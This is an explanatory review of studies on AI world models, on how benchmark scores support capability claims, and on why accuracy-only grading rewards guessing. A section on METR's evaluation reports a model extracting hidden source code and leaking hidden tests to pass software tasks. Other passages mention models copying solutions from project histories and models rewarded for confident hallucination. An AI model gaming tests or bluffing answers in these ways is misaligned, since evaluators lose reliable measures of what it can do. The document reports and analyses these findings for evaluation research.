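The researchers trained one network on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. They checked how often each network's top prediction was an illegal move, and how often a probe misjudged whether a square was black, white or empty. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network. The table gives the probe error for the best layer.

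| Network | Illegal top moves | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes do better than that even on an untrained network, because some information about the moves passes through random layers. The untrained network is therefore the fair baseline, and compared with it, both trained networks had learned a good deal about the board.

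Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another network on synthetic games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. Different orders of play can lead to the same position, so some test positions may have been familiar, but the network had never seen the sequences of moves that led to them.

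For the intervention, the researchers chose one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified its disc as the other colour. They repeated this at every later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore the original colour from the record of earlier moves. The network's predicted moves then tended to fit the altered board, which is evidence that it uses the representation to predict moves.

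The linear probes' poor results depended on how the discs were labelled. In a 2023 follow-up, Neel Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. These probes had an error below 10%. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the information in the wrong form.

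The championship network was worse at both the rules and the board, but this is only weak evidence that skill comes at the expense of accuracy. The synthetic dataset had nearly 180 times as many games and covered a much wider variety of positions. Also, neither network learned to win. Both were trained to predict moves, and the championship network's training moves came from people who were trying to win. The two networks therefore differed in their data but not in what they were optimised to do.

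A later study, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), suggests that dataset size is especially important. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model, some from scratch and some already trained on ordinary text, on different numbers of games. With 20,000 games of each type, the models trained on championship games had lower error rates in all fourteen comparisons, at 4.8% to 19.7% against 23.7% to 41.5% for those trained on synthetic games. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model had an error rate below 0.1%.

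The reversal removes most of the reason for blaming the first network's mistakes on skilled play. It doesn't show that networks learn the rules better from championship games. The tests probably used the same kind of game as the training, and strong players repeat familiar openings, so their games may be easier to predict.

Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row. The best-trained models made illegal single moves less than 0.1% of the time, but made errors in 2.8% to 6.2% of the two-move sequences. If the errors were independent, the two-move rate would be below 0.2%, so the one-move score greatly overstates how well the models handle even slightly longer sequences.

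Their other main test compared the models with one another. They looked for a simple mathematical transformation to align one model's activations with another's, and found that the aligned activations were very similar. This suggests that different networks tend to represent the game in much the same way. But networks trained on the same games could share the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with the real board.

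### Streets and orbits

Behavioural tests have exposed larger gaps. In a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, a language model's directions around Manhattan failed when the researchers blocked a few streets. Networks trained on random routes coped better with detours than networks trained on the shortest routes. A network trained only on efficient routes has few examples to learn from of how to recover from an unexpected turn.

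In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. The formula that best described the predicted forces also changed from one sample of data to another.

One reply is that the original task didn't require Newton's law. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and someone who knows the size and timing of an ellipse can predict where a planet will be next year. The network predicted undisturbed orbits accurately. The missing law would matter for a spacecraft that fires its engine mid-orbit, because the spacecraft would leave its original ellipse. Whether the network's world model is good enough therefore depends on which changes it has to handle,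 as was the case with the blocked streets in Manhattan.

### When wrong predictions train better agents

Training can improve both an agent's predictions and its performance without one causing the other. Several recent methods train language agents to predict what they will observe after each action. The agents often complete more tasks afterwards, and developers tend to attribute this to the agents' better predictions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, an audit published in September 2026, tests that explanation by training some agents to make the wrong predictions.

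The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. In training, the model reads the task, the history so far, the current observation and an action, then predicts the next observation. The reward is 1 if the prediction is similar enough to a target text and 0 otherwise, with no reward for completing chores.

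The audit compares an untrained baseline model with three trained models. The first was trained to predict the true next observation. The second was trained to predict a mismatched observation from elsewhere in the data, so it might have to predict the contents of a drawer after opening a fridge. The third received rewards by coin flip, regardless of what it wrote.

Another language model then judged the agents' predictions for 1,200 new actions. Each agent also attempted every chore 64 times. In some runs the agent had a list of the permitted actions at each step, and in others it had no list and had to compose its own commands. All figures are percentages.

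| Training | Correct predictions | Pass@1, actions listed | Pass@64, actions listed | Pass@1, no list | Pass@64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| True targets | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

When the available actions were listed, training on true targets raised single-attempt success by 25.8 points. Training on mismatched targets raised it by 23.1 points, even though it made the agent's predictions far worse than before training. About nine-tenths of the gain therefore didn't depend on learning what really happens next. When the actions weren't listed, the agent trained on true targets did worst of the three trained agents.

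The coin-flip result is harder to interpret because that training also raised prediction accuracy by 7 points. The mismatched targets separate accuracy from success much more clearly.

The biggest change after training was that the agents wasted fewer turns. When the actions were listed, the untrained model spent 63% of its steps on commands that the game didn't carry out, compared with 14% to 20% for the three trained agents. It also spent about a quarter of its steps repeating itself, compared with 2% to 3% after training. An agent can learn to issue valid commands and stop repeating itself without getting better at predicting what those commands will do. The trained agents also seemed to weigh more alternatives before acting, but the evidence for this is less reliable. The researchers checked 60 steps that a language model had labelled as changes of mind and confirmed only 40.

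At 710 fixed moments in the game, the agent trained on true targets was much more likely than the agent trained on mismatched targets to favour the true next observation over a false one. But the two agents chose similar actions after reasoning about what to do. The researchers also shuffled the rewards within each group of predictions, so that a prediction could receive another's score. For the agent with mismatched targets, this raised prediction accuracy from 27.3% to 49.6% but lowered pass@1 with the actions listed from 34.6% to 31.7%. The link between a prediction and its reward evidently helped this agent, even though it was rewarded for wrong predictions.

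In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, true targets raised prediction accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7%, and mismatched targets reduced it to 10.1%. Pass@64 rose from 9.5% before training to 11.5% with true targets, 14.5% with mismatched ones and 16.0% with coin flips. However, no agent succeeded in more than 2% of single attempts, so ScienceWorld is a poor test of which training is best.

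Coin flips also helped a related model that uses websites by looking at screenshots. Out of 201 tasks, the number it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 70 to 80 (95% confidence interval for the increase, 1 to 19 tasks). Random rewards have also raised scores in some mathematics training.

Accurate predictions may still be useful to agents despite these results. The audit covered only 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family, and the starting model was so bad at issuing commands that almost any practice might have helped. A stronger agent that rarely wastes a turn would gain less from such practice, and correct predictions might account for more of its improvement. True targets also gave the best single-attempt success rate when the actions were listed, which is the rate that matters to a user who can't try 64 times.

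### Rubik's cubes

Accuracy mattered more in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, in which Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained networks to solve Rubik's cubes. The standard network learned only from the shortest solutions to scrambled cubes. A second network first learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random turns, then trained on the solutions. A third learned both tasks at once. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for solving the cube.

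On the ordinary 3×3×3 cube, the networks solved the following shares of new scrambles using at most three more moves than the shortest solution, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| Colours first, then solutions | 23.5% | 27.9% |
| Colours and solutions together | 25.7% | 29.6% |

Most of the advantage was there before reinforcement learning, which widened it slightly. The joint version learned from the same solutions as the standard network, so the benefit can't be due to seeing more cubes. Networks trained to predict colours also represented the cube more accurately. When Gupta and colleagues replaced that representation with one of a different cube, these networks were more likely to choose a good move for the new cube, so they were evidently using the representation to choose moves.

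The researchers then kept the later training fixed and varied only the amount of colour practice, producing 41 networks for each cube size. The more accurately a probe could read the cube from a network, the more the network tended to gain from reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.80 on the 2×2×2 cube but only 0.35 on the 3×3×3 cube. Leaving out the sixth or so of networks with the lowest probe accuracy raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.84. There were reasons to leave them out. For example, some of the small-cube networks solved so few puzzles that reinforcement learning had almost no successes to reward. But the much stronger correlation for the larger cube depends on excluding these networks. More colour practice also meant more training in total, which could have helped in other ways.

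When a fixed amount of data was divided between practice and solutions, the best split in the longest training runs gave only about an eighth to practice. With more practice data than that, the networks lost more from seeing fewer solutions than they gained from a better representation. Accuracy and effectiveness both need data here, and a developer could easily devote too much of it to either.

The cube study has no equivalent of the audit's mismatched targets, so it can't rule out that some of the benefit came from the extra training signal itself. Still, the difference between the tasks could plausibly explain the different results. Every turn of a cube is legal, so a network can't improve much just by learning to avoid invalid commands. It must also write its whole solution without seeing the cube again, and one wrong belief about the colours can ruin the rest of the solution. An agent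 in ALFWorld receives a new observation after every step, so if it wrongly expects an apple in the fridge, it can open the door and see that there isn't one.

### Robots that practise in learned simulators

A robot can also practise inside a world model. The model takes camera images and a proposed movement, and generates video of what would happen. A reward model scores the result, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to improve the policy without moving the real robot. Accuracy should matter here because the policy learns directly from the predicted consequences.

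In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies inside seven learned simulators, then tested them in RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional physics simulator that stood in for the real world. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, pressed a bell in 43.8% of trials and adjusted a bottle in 55.1%. Practice in the best learned simulator for each task raised these figures to 75.0% and 70.7%. Practice in RoboTwin itself raised them to 87.3% and 78.9%, so the best learned simulators produced roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the improvement that RoboTwin did.

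Training improved on the starting policy in all 42 combinations of simulator, task and reward. But Jin and colleagues report each policy's highest score during training, which makes small gains look more reliable than they are. The weakest result on the bottle task was 56.3%, barely above the starting policy's score. The two best simulators, WoVR and Ctrl-World, lead more convincingly, because each came first on one of the tasks with all three kinds of reward.

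A separate experiment tested whether a robot controller used predictions of the future when choosing its actions. The controller adjusted the bottle successfully 66% of the time when given the true future images, 32% without them, and 33% when they were in the wrong order. Correct information about the future helped here, unlike in the audit's chores, perhaps because the controller received it while acting instead of only learning from it beforehand.

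Objective mismatch appears in robotics too. When the task was to plug in an HDMI cable, one model scored 0.456 for the similarity of its predicted touch images to the real ones but never succeeded, while another scored 0.278 and succeeded 70% of the time. The models Ctrl-World and IRASim both predicted trajectories more than three times as accurately as two commercial video generators, but policies improved much less when trained in IRASim than in Ctrl-World.

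On a real robot, policies trained in the simulators WoVR and Ctrl-World made 25% and 30% progress on lifting a bottle, compared with 10% for the starting policy. The tests used only 10 to 20 trials per condition, so the ranking of the two simulators is uncertain.

Learned simulators also give policies plenty of errors to exploit. For example, the generated video may show a gripper closing near a phone and lifting it when a real gripper would have missed, and reinforcement learning then rewards the failed grasp. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to limit this. The original WoVR starts some practice runs from recorded images of important moments, so that the simulator has less time to drift from reality. After a period of practice, the developers run the improved policy on the real system and retrain the simulator on the results.

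WoVR+ extends this approach to long tasks. Suppose a task has four stages and a policy completes each one 70% of the time. About 34 of 100 full attempts will reach the last stage, and by then the simulator will have generated everything the policy sees. If the 100 attempts are instead divided equally among the stages, with each attempt starting from recorded images of its stage, the last stage gets nearly as much practice without errors carried over from the first three. Zhou and colleagues report that success on a real four-stage task, packing a phone, rose from 30% to 75%.

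WoVR+ also changes how the policy explores. Adding separate random noise to each successive joint position made the simulated arm jitter, which degraded the predictions. WoVR+ instead shifts a whole short sequence of positions by the same random amount, so the arm tries something new but still moves smoothly. The simulator is still less accurate for unfamiliar movements. Its error on images from the robot's head camera was 0.148 for unseen demonstrations and 0.206 for the actions of an exploring policy.

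A simulator used to train policies must be accurate about bad actions as well as good ones, but demonstrations contain few bad actions. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find actions whose results a world model predicts badly. The system learns from ordinary video to propose plausible future scenes. A second network works out which action could lead to each scene, and the world model predicts the result of that action. If the prediction doesn't match the proposed scene, the world model is probably wrong about the action, so the robot tries it and adds the outcome to the training data.

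Identifying which action was taken is often easier than predicting the whole scene. To tell that a robot pushed a cup to the left, a network needs information about only the arm and the cup, whereas a world model has to predict everything in view. Liu and colleagues report that, across nine simulated tasks, their method needed about half as much data as existing methods and improved the resulting policies by more than 22%. The methods they compared differ mainly in how they choose data for the world model, so the result is fairly direct evidence that correcting a model's errors can produce better policies.

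## How a benchmark score is turned into a claim about capability

A claim about capability covers far more tasks than anyone could run, so evaluators test a model on a sample and infer how it would do on the rest. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the program's code, and has to change the code to solve the problem.

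| Step | In SWE-bench Verified | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Sample items from a domain | 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects | The items are typical of the domain, and the model hasn't already seen the solutions |
| Apply a scoring rule | A solution counts if it passes every automatic test | Correct solutions pass and incorrect ones fail |
| Run the model in a harness | Software supplies the problem and the code | The model gets the help it would have in the use that the claim is about |
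| Calculate the score | 80.9% solved | There are enough items to make luck unimportant |
| Make a claim about the domain | The model can solve about four in five problems of this kind | All of the above |
| Make a claim about general ability | The model is a better programmer than one that scored 74.9% | Other tests of programming agree, and no wider advantage explains the difference |

The final step depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as openness directly and have to infer it from answers to questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two requirements. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results. Discriminant validity means that these tests agree with one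 another more than with tests of other abilities. If scores on mathematics tests correlated as strongly with geography scores as with one another, they would be poor evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

Benchmark makers often skip these checks. *One Capability or Many?* (Louis Yiven Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity and only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

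The uncertainty due to luck is easy to estimate if the problems are a random sample. With 500 independent problems, a score of 80.9% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. But problems from the same project resemble one another, so 500 problems from 12 projects contain less information than 500 from 500 different projects. The margin also covers only problems of this kind, so adding more from the same 12 projects would not show how well the model writes Java.

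### When the tests mark answers wrongly

Scoring errors can make models look more alike than they are. Suppose a model solves a share p of the problems, but the tests reject a share r of correct solutions and accept a share w of incorrect ones. Then

score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

With r = 0.2 and w = 0.1, a model that solves 80% of the problems scores 66%, and one that solves 50% scores 45%. The 30-point difference in problems solved shrinks to a 21-point difference in scores.

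SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove such errors. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. Yet OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems the company audited. OpenAI chose these problems because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

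In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't include. One description specifies a single correction to a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other faults.

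About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If nobody could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have solved nearly 97% of the rest. Slow progress near that level could therefore mean that the benchmark has few solvable problems left. However, contamination can raise a score above 84%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case apparently by using memorised release notes for the software.

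OpenAI audited only problems that a model tended to fail, so it was likely to find overly strict tests but miss overly lenient ones, which the model would have tended to pass.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presents as more realistic and more resistant to contamination. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The engineers were more likely to notice weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which they named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared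 with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

This makes the 80.3% hard to interpret. Leaving aside the tasks with weak tests, 23% to 25% of the benchmark was broken in ways that tend to make good solutions fail. A model that failed those tasks and solved all the others would score 75% to 77%. If the reviewers were right, the best models must have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps by guessing requirements that the description left out or by copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

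### Three scores for one model

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a model that gets the right answer by cheating. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

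| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each method has a drawback. Counting the attempts as failures could underestimate Sol's capability, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

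METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The wording of the instructions may also matter, because METR thinks it can affect how often a model cheats.

### What the harness adds

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. Its scores are based on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results for one model in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private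 reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning changed Astra's score by up to 45 points in the standard harness, but by about 3 points in the adapter. The best result in the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best result in the standard harness.

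An earlier experiment suggests why memory matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record reached 175,000 characters, the harness also started deleting the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

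OpenAI recommends testing with these settings because its products use them. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's models the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should manage with a minimal interface. Both choices are reasonable, but they support different claims. The score with the adapter is more useful to someone deciding whether to use Astra through OpenAI's products. A comparison between companies needs common conditions, although the same harness can still suit one company's models better than another's.

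Comparing models' scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who says the model has effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark". On 96% of levels, Astra in the adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize doesn't claim that this makes Astra a general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real tasks lack.

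ARC Prize also tried a harness that let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game, Astra wrote one program to model moving patrols and another to check the predictions against what happened. This is direct evidence that Astra was building a world model and testing its accuracy, but ARC Prize attributes the results to Astra and its tools together.

### Estimating ability from many benchmarks

Even well-made benchmarks are hard to compare because they differ in difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put them on one scale by assuming that each AI model has a single underlying, or latent, ability. A model's score on a benchmark then depends on how far its ability C exceeds the benchmark's difficulty D:

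score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope α is large if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard and small if they vary widely. With a slope of 1, the formula gives these scores on an easier benchmark and a harder one:

| Ability | Easier benchmark (D = 0) | Harder benchmark (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
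| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next. On the easier benchmark, the gains are 38 points, then 10, then less than 2, so progress seems to be slowing to a stop. On the harder one, the first gain is 10 points and the next two are 38 each.

The formula can also compare models that took different tests. Suppose one model scored 88% on the easier benchmark and another scored 50% on the harder one. If enough other models took both, we can use their results to calculate the difference in difficulty. If that difference is 4 units, the first model's ability is 2 and the second's is 4.

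Near the top of the curve, a few faulty questions can badly distort the ability estimate, because a rise from 98% to 99% represents as much extra ability as a rise from 50% to 67%. The formula also ignores guessing, which gives 25% on average when every question has four options. Kearns uses a version that starts the curve at the guessing rate, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty would score 62.5% on a four-option test instead of 50%.

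Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60, GPT-4.5's is 2.09 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The best models' ability rose by about 0.55 a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On WinoGrande, that gap would raise the predicted score only from 89% to 93%. Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of the team worked, uses the same method, with a different scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive.

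A single ability estimate for each model reproduces the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation on average, although Ho and colleagues had estimated the abilities from the same scores. They also compared the abilities with METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

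The exceptions suggest that models specialise. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The estimates also depend on which benchmarks the researchers include. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably over-represents areas such as mathematics and reasoning, so a high ability on this scale may be weak evidence of skills that few of the benchmarks require.

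### One general ability or a common cause?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Kearns cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests across 591 models. They attributed much of this correlation to a common factor, which they called artificial general ability. A factor is an unobserved quantity that several scores depend on, and researchers infer it from how the scores vary together.

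But scores can also correlate because models differ in size. Suppose half the models in a sample are large and half are small, and the large ones score 20 points higher on average in both mathematics and history. Within each group, the two scores are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Across the whole sample, their correlation is 0.5. A researcher who ignored size would see a common factor, but that factor wouldn't help them choose between two models of the same size.

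Kearns looked for this effect in the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. In a standard analysis that assumed straight-line relationships, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. A curve based on the number of parameters explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a proxy for model size. He then built a model in which size influences several separate abilities, and each ability affects scores through an S-shaped curve. In that model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

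Kearns's results don't fully support his conclusion. S-shaped curves without an allowance for size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor broke up mainly because of the change of curve. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. A link with size also doesn't rule out a general ability, since larger models may really be better at most things.

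Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a subtask left out of the analysis. He fitted the relationship on the lowest-scoring 80% of models and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with his method, 1.47 with an existing method that also summarises the other scores, and 3.56 with model size alone. The first two errors were not significantly different statistically, but both were much lower than the error with size alone, so the other scores evidently contain information about ability that size doesn't capture. But all the subtasks were multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, so this is limited evidence about wider abilities.

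Zhu asked whether, for newer models, benchmarks based on professional work and the use of software tools measure something distinct. He used a July 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, with 12 benchmarks, four of which he classed as economic. Only 96 entries had scores on all 12, and some of these were the same model at different reasoning settings. He set his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

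The analysis extracted three factors, and one again dominated, accounting for 74.5% of the shared variation. Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu compared this factor with release date, which explained about half of its variation. Adjusting every score for release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%. That drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point increase to a 33-point fall.

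His structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. Researchers usually decide how many factors are real by comparing their strength with what random data would produce. The strongest factor accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks. The second accounted for as much as 0.91 of a benchmark, well below the 1.57 that random data of the same size would exceed only one time in twenty. Only one factor passed, both before and after the adjustment for release date, so by this test the economic benchmarks measure nothing distinct.

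Zhu got a different result from a predictive test, in which he left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best. The simple average did better with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so whatever the simple average misses isn't specific to economic work.

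Zhu recommends that benchmark makers report both academic and economic tests. But he didn't test whether the four economic benchmarks together add anything to the academic ones, which would require leaving out all four at once. When he left out one, the other three still helped to predict it. A buyer choosing between models released in the same month should also expect less from an overall index than the 77% suggests, because part of that figure comes from telling newer models from older ones.

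## Why scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A blind guess among four options scores 0.25 points on average, and a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores about 0.003, while abstaining scores 0.

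Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions. One abstains on the other 400 and scores 60%. The other guesses on them and scores about 70%, and its 300 wrong answers look just like its right ones. A buyer who compared the scores would choose the second model, although it knows no more than the first.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than its successor, GPT-5-mini, but made far more errors. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul* (Particle.news), o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. That leaves 24% correct for o4-mini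 and 22% for GPT-5-mini.

### What a wrong answer should cost

The repair is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p)L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To set this threshold at a chosen confidence t, the examiner uses L = t/(1 − t).

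| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | answer |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.47 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | abstain |

With t = 0.25, a blind guess among four options earns zero on average. Giving credit of t for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. Under this rule, with t = 0.75, a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and 0.75 if it abstains.

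Exam boards have long penalised wrong answers, as in India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a low one favours models that guess more and a high one favours models that abstain more, though the models had no information about which approach would score better. Stating the penalty also lets evaluators check whether a model abstains more as the penalty rises.

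### Why hallucination persists

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, explains separately why hallucinations arise and why they survive post-training.

They arise because some facts follow no pattern. Any language model can double as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

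error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often this classifier errs on an equal mix of valid and false statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of its training text, and is usually small after pretraining. The classifier rarely errs on spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

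Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know those birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't do so reliably because developers choose their data, methods and models by benchmark scores, and the leading benchmarks penalise models for admitting ignorance. They examined the evaluations on two popular leaderboards, plus SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers out of 10, but under its instructions an unhelpful reply should get 3 or 4, while a fair one that contains hallucinations should get 5 or 6.

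Special tests for hallucination already exist, but *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, argues that adding a few more is not enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses.

The 2026 paper tests this incentive on SimpleQA with a simple remedy. A model answers each question twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, without the check | Accuracy, with it | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without the check | The same, with it |
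|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

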